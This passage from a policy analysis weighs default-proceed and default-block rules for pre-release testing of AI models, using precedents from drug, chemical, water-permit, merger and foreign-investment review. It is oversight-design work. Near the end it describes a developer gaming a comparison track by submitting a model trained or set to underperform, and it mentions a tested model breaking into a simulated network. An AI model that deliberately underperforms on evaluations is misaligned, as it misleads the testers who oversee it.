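The extra time mattered because new evidence kept arriving. In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for long periods. Merrell's representative later said he had seen the letter around the same time but had not mentioned it in his calls to the FDA. Kelsey's team asked for more proof of safety and asked about pregnancy, since a fetus might be exposed for up to nine months. Merrell offered a warning label but no study. On 30 November 1961, it told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing the drug over a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its own application the following March.

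The news from Germany came 444 days after Merrell's first filing. The 180-day cap would have expired on 11 March 1961 if counted from that filing, but each resubmission restarted the count. Without those restarts, the FDA could still have refused the drug for lack of information, but it would have had to defend the refusal at a hearing, and Kelsey says the objection about pregnancy was largely theoretical at the time.

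This is a single case, remembered because the reviewer was right. The same letters could have delayed a harmless sleeping pill just as long, and that delay would have been forgotten. The outcome also depended heavily on who reviewed the application. Kelsey thought it was not "sporting" to set an application aside and then send a letter calling it incomplete as the 60 days ran out. But only office custom discouraged this, and the present-day complaint about FDA questions on day 29 suggests how easily such a custom can weaken.

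The hold on sales also had a large gap, because the law exempted drugs that qualified experts were investigating. Merrell used the exemption to send thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, some of whom had heard that approval was close and that they did not need to keep careful records. The FDA had a list of only 30 or 40 investigators until April 1962, when it learned the full number. It then had to contact the doctors one by one to recover the drug. It linked ten American cases of limb defects to these supplies and at least seven more to thalidomide obtained overseas, though Kelsey did not think the count was complete.

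A hold on AI models that exempts trusted partners has the same weakness. If the rule doesn't limit the number of partners or make the developer report who they are, the developer can distribute a model widely before the hold ends by calling the recipients testers.

### What the 1962 law changed

Reformers had fought over the drug laws for five or six years before thalidomide. Kelsey recalls that once the newspapers had the story, Congress passed the new law almost immediately. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962), nobody could sell a new drug without an approved application. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) later described the change as replacing applications that took effect automatically with a requirement for affirmative approval.

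The law gave officials 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, to either approve the drug or offer a hearing on whether it could be approved. An applicant who asked for the hearing within 30 days was entitled to have it start within another 90 days, and to get a decision within 90 days of the final briefs. But the new procedure attached no consequence to missing the 180-day deadline, so a delayed drug stayed off the market, whereas before 1962 a missed deadline had allowed the drug to be sold.

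The effect of the new default is hard to separate from the effects of the 1962 law's other changes. The law also required drug makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave officials more control over trials, and set new manufacturing standards. Any of these changes could slow reviews or reduce the number of new drugs, so a before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the whole law.

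The 1962 law also let the head of the department suspend an approval at once if a drug posed an imminent hazard. Under the 1938 rules, officials had to give notice and offer a hearing before they could suspend a drug already on sale, and Kelsey describes withdrawal as a tedious procedure. This made the old default more dangerous, because when officials mistakenly let a drug through by not objecting, the mistake was slow to correct. A default-proceed rule for online models would need a similar power from the start.

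### Chemicals: the same ninety days, a different consequence

The reform of chemicals law tests the default more directly, because the deadline did not change. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, and the agency has 90 days to review the notice, with up to 90 more for good cause. Before 2016, the company could start production if the agency did not act in time. Since the 2016 amendments, the company has had to wait until the EPA makes a formal finding on the chemical's risk.

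The agency has mostly missed the deadline since then. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the EPA typically finished within the 90 days less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022. Chemical Processing reported a similar figure from the chemical industry's trade association, which counted 28 of 399 chemicals under review, or 7%, for which the EPA had met its deadlines.

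These figures also make the agency look slightly faster than it is. According to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), the 90 days start only when the EPA has checked that a notice is complete, so companies wait longer than the official time.

People disagree about the cause of the delays. The EPA told GAO that the main reason was a lack of resources, including staff, and its officials say the duty to make a finding on every chemical greatly increased their work. Bennett of the group PEER, a critic of the industry, told Chemical Processing that 36 scientists were handling thousands of requests and that companies supplied poor information. GAO's auditors put more weight on management, faulting the agency for lacking a standard review process (Borst, 2025, *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*).

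The number of filings does not explain the delays well. The EPA received 2,623 notices between the 2016 reform and November 2024, about 300 a year, but only 192 in fiscal 2024. It also had to handle almost as many exemption requests. Slow reviews may have caused the fall in notices by discouraging companies from submitting new chemicals.

GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, too few to represent the industry, and 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, and nine were frustrated at not knowing where their notice stood. Six said it favoured existing chemicals over new ones. A hold on AI models could similarly favour existing models, because customers keep using the old model while the new one waits. If the new model has better safeguards, the delay harms safety as well as business.

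Judging whether the reform was worth the delay would require knowing how much harm it prevented. Comparing the share of chemicals that the EPA restricted before and after 2016 would be a start. But a rise could mean that reviewers who must reach a finding notice more risks, or that they restrict doubtful chemicals because that is the quickest way to finish the file.

In the 2016 amendments, Congress tried to discourage delays by requiring the EPA to refund the filing fee if it misses the deadline. The agency must still make its finding. The backlog suggests that losing the fee is too weak an incentive, at least for an agency that says it lacks staff.

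Outsiders can also challenge a required finding in court. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two non-governmental organisations sued in August 2026 over the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. If the EPA had let the 90 days lapse under the old rule, a court would have had no written finding to examine. An AI rule that required approval could likewise open clearances to lawsuits, which would make testers more careful and probably slower.

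The main warning for AI is that an overworked agency causes growing delays under a default-block rule, because unfinished cases stay in the queue and hold up the next ones. Under a default-proceed rule, the agency lets products through without a full review. CAISI's two hypothetical teams had an average queue of about 160 days, far beyond the roughly 20 extra days at which blocking stopped being the better choice in the earlier break-even calculation. On those numbers, Congress would need to fund a third team before adopting a default-block rule.

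### Water permits: the clock that both sides restarted

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act requires applicants for federal licences to ask the state to certify a project's effect on water quality if the project, such as a hydroelectric dam, may discharge into the state's waters. If the state fails to act within a reasonable period, which cannot exceed one year, the licence no longer needs its certification. The federal agency must still decide whether to grant the licence, so the project is not approved just because the state did not act.

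Applicants and states found a way around the one-year limit. The electricity company PacifiCorp ran dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. The dams' licence expired in 2006, and they kept running on annual interim licences even though they did not meet modern environmental standards. In 2010 the company, the two states and other groups agreed on a plan to remove some of the dams. The agreement put the states' water reviews on hold and required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary to avoid reaching the one-year limit. Each year the company used a single one-page letter to withdraw its request and resubmit the same one.

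The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, was not part of the deal. In 2012 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses dams, to declare that the states had lost their authority over the project. FERC refused because it treated each letter as a new request with its own one-year deadline. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision. The judges found that the letters were not new requests, called the states' conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness", and held that both states had given up their authority.

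When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, and four of them had waited more than ten years. An incomplete application could also cause a long wait, so these figures do not show how many applicants had used the same trick.

The court did not decide how different a second request must be to restart the year, because PacifiCorp had never changed its request. Another appeals court had earlier suggested that a state with an incomplete application could deny it without prejudice, which lets the applicant try again, or ask the applicant to withdraw and resubmit it. Mondaq's *EPA Proposes Limitations to States Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power* describes states, including California, using both methods to gain time.

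Under a final rule that EPA (2026) announced on 2 December, states and tribes will no longer be allowed to ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests, and one checklist will determine when any request is ready for review. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026). A state that needs more than a year will then have to refuse the request or lose its say, so the rule may produce more refusals as well as faster decisions.

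In the Klamath case, neither the applicant nor the states wanted the year to run out, so it fell to a third party to object. The same could happen if a developer and a tester agreed to keep extending a hold while thousands of "partners" used the model. An AI statute could let affected outsiders, such as a hospital worried about attacks, ask for a decision in such cases.

### Europe's deemed clearance

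A regulator's silence has a stronger legal effect under European Union merger law than under American merger law. The EU's 2004 Merger Regulation bars companies from completing a large merger until the European Commission clears it. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If it has serious doubts, it opens an in-depth investigation of 90 working days, which can be extended to 125 through concessions and agreed extensions.

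If the Commission misses either deadline, the law treats the merger as cleared, a rule called *deemed clearance*. But in the United States, the government may still sue after the wait ends. Europe's rule gives the companies much more certainty and the Commission much more reason to decide on time.

The Commission has some protection against running out of time. The first clock starts only when the notification is complete, and it can stop if the companies fail to answer a formal demand for information. Companies therefore usually discuss drafts with officials for weeks or months before they file. The official 25 days don't include these discussions, much as the EPA's 90 days don't include its completeness check.

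Europe's experience cannot show the effect of the default rule alone, because the Commission can also prohibit a merger without first going to court. An agency with that power can meet a hard deadline by refusing. Senator Warner's bill sets a hard deadline but grants no power to refuse, so deemed clearance would add nothing except perhaps a false impression that the NSA had approved the model.

### Rules between the two defaults

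Each of these regimes combines a default with some arrangement for extra time.

| Regime | First deadline | If it passes without a decision | Extra time the law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1938 law | 60 days | The company may sell the drug | Up to day 180 after filing |
| New drugs, 1962 law | 180 days | The drug stays off the market | As much as the applicant agrees to |
| New chemicals before 2016 | 90 days | The company may make the chemical | Up to 90 days |
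| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days | The company must keep waiting | Up to 90 days |
| State water certification | A reasonable period, at most a year | The state loses its say, but the project still needs a federal licence | None beyond one year |
| EU mergers | 25 working days | The merger counts as cleared | 10 working days in some cases, then an in-depth stage of 90 to 125 |

The 1938 law's design, as written, is a reasonable model for online AI services. It let a product go ahead by default after a hold that could be extended once, up to a fixed limit. Suppose testers could hold Heron for 30 days and extend the hold once, in writing, to no later than day 90. On 3 March they could cite their finding that Heron broke into a simulated network and extend the hold until 24 March, when Calder finishes its repairs in the earlier example. By day 90, which would be 2 May, the testers would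 have to seek a prohibition or let the release go ahead.

The thalidomide and Klamath dam cases suggest how such a cap would fail. Officials could keep finding the notice incomplete, or Calder could agree to refile it. The statute should therefore count the 90 days from the first complete notice, whatever happens afterwards, and give testers only a few days to check a notice against a fixed list. A changed model would need its own notice, and the law would have to define how large a change counts, a question the Hoopa Valley court did not answer. Under a firm cap, a reviewer in Kelsey's position might run out of time with nothing stronger than a theoretical objection, unless testers could also stop a release for lack of information, as the FDA can stop a drug trial.

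A default-block rule can instead let the developer ask a court to order a decision. Federal courts can already order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but a judge can only set a date for the decision, and an understaffed tester might meet it by refusing the model or approving it without finishing the tests. The lawsuit would also have to be fast, because a developer that waited six months for a court order might no longer want to release the model. A statute could let the developer petition on the first day after the deadline and give the judge two weeks to set the date.

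Section 401 offers a third arrangement that could help where several agencies review the same model. Each agency would have 30 days to object or lose its say on that model, so a single agency could no longer hold up a release by stalling, as it might under CFIUS's consensus rule. The release would still be blocked until one lead tester approved it, which matters for published weights because a mistaken release is permanent.

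## Whether regulators meet deadlines, and what deadlines do to decisions

A deadline for the tester helps only if the tester meets it and still does the work properly. Researchers have studied whether American federal agencies, especially the FDA, do both, but their evidence is observational because nobody has assigned deadlines at random.

### How often agencies are late

Congress often orders an agency to write a regulation by a set date. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, assembled data on these orders and found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly and that most deadlines fall on a handful of agencies. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to issue interim final rules, which skip the usual public comment beforehand.

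Atherley (2015), *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, used the government's register of planned regulations to measure how often agencies finish on time. The register listed about 4,320 deadlines set by statute between 1995 and 2014, and nearly 2,700 had enough information to judge. Agencies met between 46% and 51% of those, depending on which kinds of deadline Atherley counted. The method favoured the agencies, because when the register gave only a month, Atherley assumed that the agency acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. But agencies supply their own dates, and more than a third of the deadlines had no usable data, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

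Some programmes do far worse. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA’s Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* found that 196 of 200 regulations under three Clean Air Act programmes since 1993 were late, with an average delay of 2,072 days (more than five and a half years). The institute campaigns against regulation and chose programmes that suited its case. Sometimes the agency never issues the regulation (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019, *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*).

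These figures are a poor forecast for an AI hold. An agency typically needs 500 to 600 days just to turn a proposed regulation into a final one, and Congress often allows less than two years for the whole process. Testing one model is a smaller task that the tester repeats many times, so it is more like reviewing a drug application.

### What punctual regulators have in common

Agencies met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts set, compared with about half of those in statutes. Atherley attributes the gap partly to enforcement, since a judge can enforce a court's deadline directly, while often nobody is in a position to sue over a statutory one. Judges may also set deadlines that are easier to meet, because they usually step in after the agency has had years to start work.

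The FDA shows how money can change an agency's pace. The 1962 drug law gave it 180 days to review a drug but set no consequence for lateness, and by 1991 the average review took 33 months. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying for reviews and the FDA accepted goals for finishing them. By 2001 the average was 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

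The FDA's central goal is to decide on 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, or within six months for *priority* drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock now starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. A letter to the company explaining why the FDA cannot approve the drug yet counts as a decision, so a drug can go through several on-time reviews and still take years to reach patients.

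No law forces the FDA to meet these goals, but the fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs. The FDA's annual reports to Congress show that it has met the 90% goal for most types of application in most years, though it still misses individual dates. In June 2025 the company KalVista announced that the FDA would be late with its decision on a drug for hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the drug within three weeks of the missed date.

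The EPA's refunds for late chemical reviews have not ended its delays, probably because one refund costs an agency much less than losing a whole fee programme would. The FDA's drug centre also grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Because Congress gave the FDA money and deadlines at the same time, nobody can say how much either would have achieved alone. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI statute with a short deadline and no funding for the tester would produce results closer to the EPA's than the FDA's.

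### Faster decisions and weaker analysis

Deadlines that agencies take seriously can make their work worse. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews the evidence from outside drug regulation. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall scored about a decade of the EPA's economic analyses and found that they were better when the EPA and its White House reviewers had more time. Patrick McLaughlin and Jerry Ellig found that the White House spent less time reviewing regulations that had deadlines.

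A court's deadline can also harm work unrelated to the lawsuit. The legal scholar Eric Biber argued that when a court orders an agency to finish one regulation, the agency moves people from other tasks that it may consider more important. An AI tester would be especially exposed. If it had two teams, a court order to finish Heron in two weeks could leave only one team for all the other models in the queue.

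### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The best-known evidence comes from drugs, because doctors and companies keep reporting safety problems after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter, whose model of a reputation-conscious regulator came up earlier, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. They found that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to receive a *black-box warning*, the most serious warning on a drug's label.

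The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. The corrections raised the rate from 14% to 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and from 3% to 5% for the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

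That is about 13 drugs against 11, so small errors matter. If three of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test. The dispute over a few warnings was therefore serious, although the corrected data still supported the original conclusion.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, then did a larger study in two steps. They first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen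 nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines, the chance of approval had been unusually low in the sixth month. Other drugs showed a similar peak in the twelfth month, which moved to the tenth when the deadline did.

In the second step, they compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest of a sample of 337 drugs approved after 1992. The pre-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second estimate is very uncertain, and its standard error is consistent with a ratio from about 1.5 to about 32.

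The drugs themselves could explain the difference if easy ones get through early and difficult ones take until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. They also compared drugs approved just before their deadlines with drugs approved after similarly long reviews before deadlines existed, and the result held. These checks make this explanation less plausible but cannot rule it out, because reviewers may see warning signs in an application that databases don't record.

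Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported on a study by Nicholas Downing and others that again linked approval near a deadline to later safety problems. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found no such link in an internal FDA database. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 study, co-wrote that paper.

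| Study | Drugs | Problems counted | Result for approvals near a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, revised | 314, approved 1993–2005 | Black-box warnings and withdrawals | 15%, against 5% for other drugs |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | The same, plus safety alerts and discontinued dosage forms | Higher for all but discontinued dosage forms |
| Downing and others | 222, approved 2001–2010 | The same as 2008, plus FDA safety communications | Higher |
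| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | Black-box warnings and withdrawals | No link |

The studies differ in what they cover. Of the 123 problems in Downing's data, 59 were safety communications, which Schick and colleagues did not count. Schick and colleagues also covered only small-molecule drugs, while Downing included biological medicines. Their data had only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings, so they could have missed a real difference of moderate size. On balance the evidence favours some effect, partly because a team outside the original dispute also found one. But the true figure is probably well below sevenfold, or even threefold.

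The most likely cause is that reviewers run short of time for the last steps. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they rushed to finalise drug labels at the end of a review. Labels tell doctors who should not take a drug and what doses are dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside expert committees less often after the deadlines took effect.

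For an AI model, the last steps are checking whether a repair works and telling trusted partners what to defend against. A tester who is late will be tempted to cut these first, even though they turn a finding into protection. The FDA's experience also suggests that default-block rules may not prevent rushed approvals. A drug cannot go on sale until the FDA approves it, yet the deadline still seems to have pushed reviewers to approve some drugs too soon. If Congress made CAISI approve every model and then punished it for lateness, CAISI could meet its deadline by approving models it had not finished testing.

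### The December surge

Regulators also hurry to meet deadlines that are not set by law. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals going back to 1980 in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also clustered in the last ten days of each month.

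Cohen and colleagues used holidays to check the explanation. In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals rose in the United States but not elsewhere. Before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. The researchers concluded that officials were finishing pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The European estimate was statistically stronger than the American one, which just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Drugs that more people take attract more reports, but the pattern remained after adjusting for sales in the American data. December drugs were no more novel than others. Companies also did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision, since drugs that were due for one when the company applied had no more reported problems.

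Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the harm by multiplying 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports per drug and by the 20% excess, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which implies roughly 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions gave as many as 9,000. These estimates deserve little weight, because a report does not establish that the drug caused the death, and the calculation attributes the whole excess to hurry. Cohen and colleagues also concede that if regulators are usually too cautious, quicker review could do more good than harm. But that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only in December.

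They suggest limiting the approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or putting drugs approved in a rush into a "holding tank" for a second look after the holidays. A monthly limit would suit AI badly, because it would delay a developer whose rivals filed at the same time. The second look is more useful. For an online service, testers could repeat their most important tests in January while the model was on sale. For published weights, the second look would have to come before release.

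An AI developer could also time its notice around holidays and weekends more easily than a drug company can, because a 30-day hold has a predictable end date. If Calder gave notice on Friday 4 December 2026, the 30 days would run to Sunday 3 January and contain only 18 working days, several of them in weeks when many specialists are away. Counting the hold in working days would remove most of this advantage.

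### When the tester is closed

When a government shutdown stops an agency's work, its deadlines may keep running. Agencies handled their deadlines in very different ways during the 43-day shutdown that began on 1 October 2025.

CFIUS paused its review deadlines. The merger agencies kept accepting filings and let the 30-day waits run but stopped granting early termination, so even harmless deals waited the full period. The FDA used leftover fees to continue drug reviews it had already started. It could not accept new applications that required a fee, because it had no authority to collect the new year's fees until Congress passed a budget.

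The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews companies' filings before they sell shares to the public, is subject to a default-proceed rule that companies rarely use. Under a 1933 law, a filing takes effect automatically after 20 days, but companies normally add a clause that postpones this until the staff have finished their review. In October, with most of its staff at home because of the shutdown, the SEC told companies they could leave the clause out. Navan, a travel-software company, did so and sold shares to the public at the end of the month.

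Legislators writing an AI statute would have to choose between these arrangements. A clock that kept running could have expired while the testers were furloughed, as in the earlier CFIUS comparison. If the clock had stopped, the budget dispute would have delayed each developer by an extra 43 days. At the $5 million a day assumed earlier, that delay would have cost $215 million per model.

CAISI depends on congressional appropriations, so a shutdown would probably send most of its staff home, while the NSA would be more likely to keep working. The simplest protection would be to fund the tester with fees that it can carry over from year to year, and to give it explicit authority to keep collecting them during a shutdown. The FDA lacked that authority. Failing that, the statute could stop the clock during a shutdown, up to a fixed limit for online services and until the testers return for published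 weights.

### Applying the evidence to a small tester

CAISI's budget would support roughly 29 technical staff, while the FDA's drug centre had about 80 times as many employees in 2005. A large agency can lend reviewers to a team whose case is running late. At CAISI, a single difficult model could occupy half the available staff, so the rush before a deadline might be worse than at the FDA. AI testers also produce much of their own evidence, so rushing could leave them with none on some risks.

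The numbers in the drug studies do not transfer to AI models. Nobody can convert a threefold rise in black-box warnings into a rise in missed AI flaws, because AI has no equivalent record of harm and there is no agreement on what such a record should count. CAISI also could not repeat the studies on its own cases. To detect a difference as large as 15% versus 5% by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 140 releases in each group. At 25 releases a year, that would take more than 11 years, and by then the models and tests would have changed too much to compare.

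A pile-up of clearances at the deadline would be visible much sooner. If testers recorded the date of every clearance and every planned test they dropped, a year or two of records would show whether they were finishing their work or running out of time. They could also keep testing models for a month after release and count the serious flaws they found, which would directly measure what a longer hold would have caught.

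## Clearing a model before the hold ends

Testers are less likely to rush at the deadline if they have already cleared the easy cases. Releasing a harmless model early also spares its developer an unnecessary wait. Merger officials and CFIUS both have procedures for early clearance, but neither procedure has worked as smoothly as intended.

### Early termination of merger reviews

Companies that file a merger notice can ask the FTC and DOJ to end the 30-day wait early. If neither agency sees a reason to investigate, the companies may close the deal at once. The agencies granted between 73% and 80% of these requests each year from 2016 to 2020.

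| Fiscal year | Requests | Granted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,507 | 1,107 | 73% |
| 2020 | 1,133 | 861 | 76% |
| 2021 | 2,124 | 417 | 20% |
| 2022 | 1,345 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 780 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 858 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 911 | 265 | 29% |

On 4 February 2021 the agencies stopped granting early termination. The FTC cited a record number of filings, a change of administration and the pandemic, and expected the suspension to be brief. Its acting chair, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, said, "We will presume we need those 30 days." A similar suspension in March 2020, while the agencies moved to electronic filing, had lasted two weeks.

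The suspension of early termination lasted four years. *Early Termination's Termination*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposed the suspension, recounts the objections of two FTC commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson. They pointed out that the agencies had kept granting requests in November 2020, when filings were double those of a year earlier. By 2022, monthly filings had fallen below their February 2021 level, and the suspension was still in place. Edwards, in Competition Policy International, quotes the head of the FTC's competition bureau, Holly Vedova, who wanted to change the mindset that "merger review is a customer service". Petrizzi and Johnson (2021) explained on the FTC's behalf that there was an exception for deals already under a second request, which may account for the eight grants in the next three fiscal years.

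Winston & Strawn's *New Year, New HSR* reports that the FTC tied the return of early termination to its longer filing form, and both arrived in February 2025. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) notes that the 29% grant rate for that year includes several months before the restart. About 62% of the year's transactions were filed from February onwards. If requests followed the same pattern, the agencies granted roughly 47% of those made after the restart, still well below the old rate.

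Nobody seems to have measured what the suspension of early termination cost. The American Action Forum calls it a needless and costly burden but gives no sum. At a 75% grant rate, about 2,200 more deals would have been cleared early in fiscal 2022 to 2024. Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang (2018), in *Antitrust merger review costs and acquirer lobbying*, studied 370 large deals from 2008 to 2014 and found that early termination typically came 12 days after filing. At that pace, the 2,200 deals would have saved 18 days each, or about 40,000 days in all.

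Most of those days of waiting may have done little harm, however. In the same study, deals that left the waiting period early typically took another 60 days to close, while those that waited the full 30 days took another 31. After adjusting for deal characteristics, Fidrmuc and colleagues found no significant difference in the time to completion. Acquirers' share prices also did not react significantly to early termination. Both companies in every deal were publicly traded, and such deals often have to wait for shareholder votes and other approvals anyway. A small private sale that was ready to close could have been delayed by the full 18 days.

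An AI developer is more like the small private seller. Once Calder has finished Heron and prepared its launch, the hold may be the only thing delaying the release, so early clearance would be worth more to Calder than to most merging companies.

The FTC also publishes a notice naming the companies whenever it grants early termination, so some choose to wait out the period, Dayal reports in *Dealmakers Welcome Speedier Review of Some M&A Transactions*. An AI rule should keep this feature, since a public list of early clearances, with reasons, would help outsiders spot favouritism.

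### The short form for foreign investment

CFIUS has 30 days to assess a short declaration, compared with 45 for the first stage of a full notice. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the companies that it cannot decide from the declaration alone, which lawyers call a "shrug". After a shrug, the companies can still file a notice if they want the safe harbour.

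Of the 140 declarations from 2025, CFIUS cleared 92 (66%), asked for a full notice in 36 cases (26%) and could not decide in 11 (8%). The companies withdrew the other one. The clearance rate was 78% in 2024 and 76% in 2023. More of the full notices in 2025 had started as declarations (Clifford Chance, *CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), declarations work best for investors from allied countries in less sensitive sectors, while deals involving critical technology or defence contracts often warrant a full notice.

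The short form saves paperwork, but less time than it appears to. The median assessment in 2025 took 30 days, the full time allowed. A company must then start again with a full notice if CFIUS asks for one, or if CFIUS reaches no decision and the company still wants the safe harbour. At the 2025 rates, a company that needs formal clearance has a one-in-three chance of waiting another 45 days after the first 30, so its expected wait is about 45 days. At the 2024 rates it was 39 days. Filing the full notice first would also take 45 days if the notice cleared in the first stage.

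For AI, the better design is to make the quick check the first week of the ordinary hold. A model that fails the check continues to day 8 with a week of testing done, so its developer loses nothing by trying.

The Treasury plans to turn its 2025 pilot for frequent filers into a faster track called the Known Investor Program, which CFIUS says will not change the legal process. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026) lists the proposed entry criteria, including a history of filings, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) stresses that membership would not guarantee an outcome or remove the duty to file. A Treasury official expects the full program to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official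 says*, 2026), so there is no record yet of whether it shortens reviews.

### An update to a model already tested

A small update to a model that testers already know is probably the easiest AI case for early clearance. METR spent a week less on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than on GPT-5 for this reason. The tester would need both versions, a list of everything the developer changed, and results from the same tests on each. The amount of extra training doesn't reliably indicate how much a model has changed, because brief fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

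The obvious way to game this track is to split a large advance into small updates. Suppose the rule allows early release of any update that scores no more than 15% above the previous version. Five updates at that limit would double the score (1.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.01) without any of them getting a full test. Comparing each update with the last version that went through the whole hold would prevent this. Merger law treats split purchases similarly, adding the buyer's earlier purchases to the new one.

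The size of the allowance matters a good deal. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, a developer keeping pace with the frontier would use up a 15% allowance in about three weeks and a 50% allowance in about nine. The limit should also apply to each risk separately, because an average score can hide a jump in biology when results in other areas are flat.

### A model weaker than those already public

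If a stronger model is already on sale, releasing a weaker one adds little danger. Testers may also find it easier to rank two models than to measure one. METR could not precisely determine GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon but still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others.

The tester would have to check, using its own scaffolds, that the comparison holds for each dangerous ability, and that the public model offers that ability to the public. GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions were open only to a small group at launch, so a model that matched Astra and offered those functions to everyone would be a new danger. So could a model with published weights, if the stronger public model it was compared with were only an online service.

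A developer could game this track by submitting a model that underperforms, whether by training it to do so, setting it to a low level of effort, or withholding the tools that customers will get. The tester therefore needs both the product as customers will use it and a version without safeguards. A default-proceed rule could also weaken the standard over time, because one dangerous model released without testing would become the basis of comparison for every later one. Only models that have completed a full test should be used for comparison, unless a foreign developer has already published the weights of an equally capable model and the harm would happen anyway.

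### A developer with a clean record

The case for clearing a repeat filer's model early is weaker, because a good record is evidence about the company and the hold is meant to examine the model. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly even in a careful developer's model. Carpenter's finding that the FDA favoured familiar companies is another reason for caution.

A developer's record can still save time on the parts of a review that concern the developer. The tester would check whether past test results held up, whether the developer reported incidents promptly, and whether it kept the conditions of earlier clearances. A good record would let the tester skip most questions about the developer when reviewing its next model, much as the Treasury hopes to do with known investors.

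A trusted developer may also file a notice in its own name for a model that someone else trained. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German drug company whose purchase of another German company worried CFIUS because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm. An unknown laboratory could similarly license its model to a trusted developer, so the filing should state who trained the model. A developer can also keep a clean record by not looking for problems, so a record with no reported incidents should prompt questions.

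### Trusted partners first

Partners could receive a model on day 7 while the public waits until day 30. Under the June order, by contrast, the window closes when the partners get the model. The tester would have to verify who the partners are and what each one has to defend. It would also have to verify that the developer keeps the weights, logs the partners' use and can cut off access.

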